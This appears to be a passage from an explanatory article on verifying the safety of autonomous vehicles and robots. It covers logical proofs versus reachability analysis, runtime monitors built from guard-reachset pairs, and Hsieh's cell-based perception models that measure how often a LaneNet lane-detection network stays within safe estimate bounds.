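A proof in logic can cover every braking rate, every starting state that meets its conditions, and any number of rounds. A reachability tool usually works with specific numbers and a time limit. However, the tools in the traffic benchmark could handle sines, cosines and a detailed controller, which Ishii had to remove or simplify.

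Logical proofs also take expert work to write and maintain. Ishii had to redo the ground-robot proofs from scratch because the current version of KeYmaera X no longer includes some of the proof procedures that the originals relied on.

A guard-reachset pair is easier to turn into a monitor than a differential equation is, because the pair is already a formula about measured values unless it contains a hidden variable. The monitor raises an alarm if the guard was true before a round and the reachset predicate is false during it.

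However, a monitor based on a loose set can miss a fault. Under the 5% overshoot rule, a vehicle at 95 metres with its target at 100 should go no further than 100.25. If a fault takes it to 103, a monitor based on that rule raises an alarm, but one based on the coarse pair does not, because that pair allows any position up to 106. The geofence proof is still valid because it relied only on the coarse pair, but the engineer gets no early warning.

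### Why camera-based perception resists both

A car can use a camera and a neural network to estimate how far it is from the centre of its lane. Neither kind of model handles this camera input well, because nobody can write a formula that picks out exactly the images that show a lane. An image of 224 × 224 pixels can take more than 10³⁶²⁰⁰⁰ forms, and its content depends on lighting, weather and road markings in ways that no equation describes.

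Hsieh therefore treats the camera and the network as a single sensor with two outputs, the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading relative to the lane. In a simulator, the true values are known. He divides the car's positions and headings into cells and builds an approximate perception model for each cell in three steps:

1. Fit a linear function that predicts the network's average estimate from the true values.
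2. Calculate how far an estimate can be from that average before the controller's response breaks the invariant.
3. Measure how many of the network's actual estimates fall within that distance.

Suppose a car is 1 metre left of centre and the network's average estimate is 0.9 metres. If estimates within 0.3 metres of that average are safe, the model allows estimates from 0.6 to 1.2 metres. If the network's estimates for 285 of 300 test images fall in that range, the measured precision is 95%.

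In reachset conformance, an engineer first enlarges the model until it contains all the recordings, then checks whether it is safe. Hsieh's method reverses this order, so its model is safe by construction, but the network's real estimates may fall outside it.

#### Measured precision

Hsieh tested this on a simulated electric vehicle that used LaneNet, a neural network for detecting lanes. The images showed roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. Each cell had at least 300 test images, so with 90% confidence its true precision is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured value. In the example above, the true precision is therefore at least 88.8%, with the same confidence.

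Several of the 160 cells in the finest division had a precision above 90%. Precision was also higher in tests limited to two-lane roads, because the network's estimates varied less there.

Precision was close to zero around the lane centre, although the car is safest there, because Hsieh's invariant requires that the car's combined error in position and heading never increases. If the car is perfectly centred and aligned, even a tiny estimation error makes it steer away and increases the combined error, so the invariant allows almost no wrong estimates. A looser invariant, which only requires the combined error to stay below a fixed limit, avoided the problem at the centre, but precision was then low near the limit.

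Like the guarantees for sets learned from simulation, a precision of 90% describes only the sampled conditions. Hsieh warns that it does not mean the car is safe 90% of the time. The chance of at least one estimate falling outside the model grows with the number of images, although such an estimate does not necessarily cause an accident.

Runtime monitoring is also difficult, because checking an estimate requires the true position, which the camera is supposed to provide. A second accurate sensor, such as GPS, could supply it. But Hsieh also studies drones that use cameras to hold a formation, and such systems are attractive partly because they can fly where GPS does not work.
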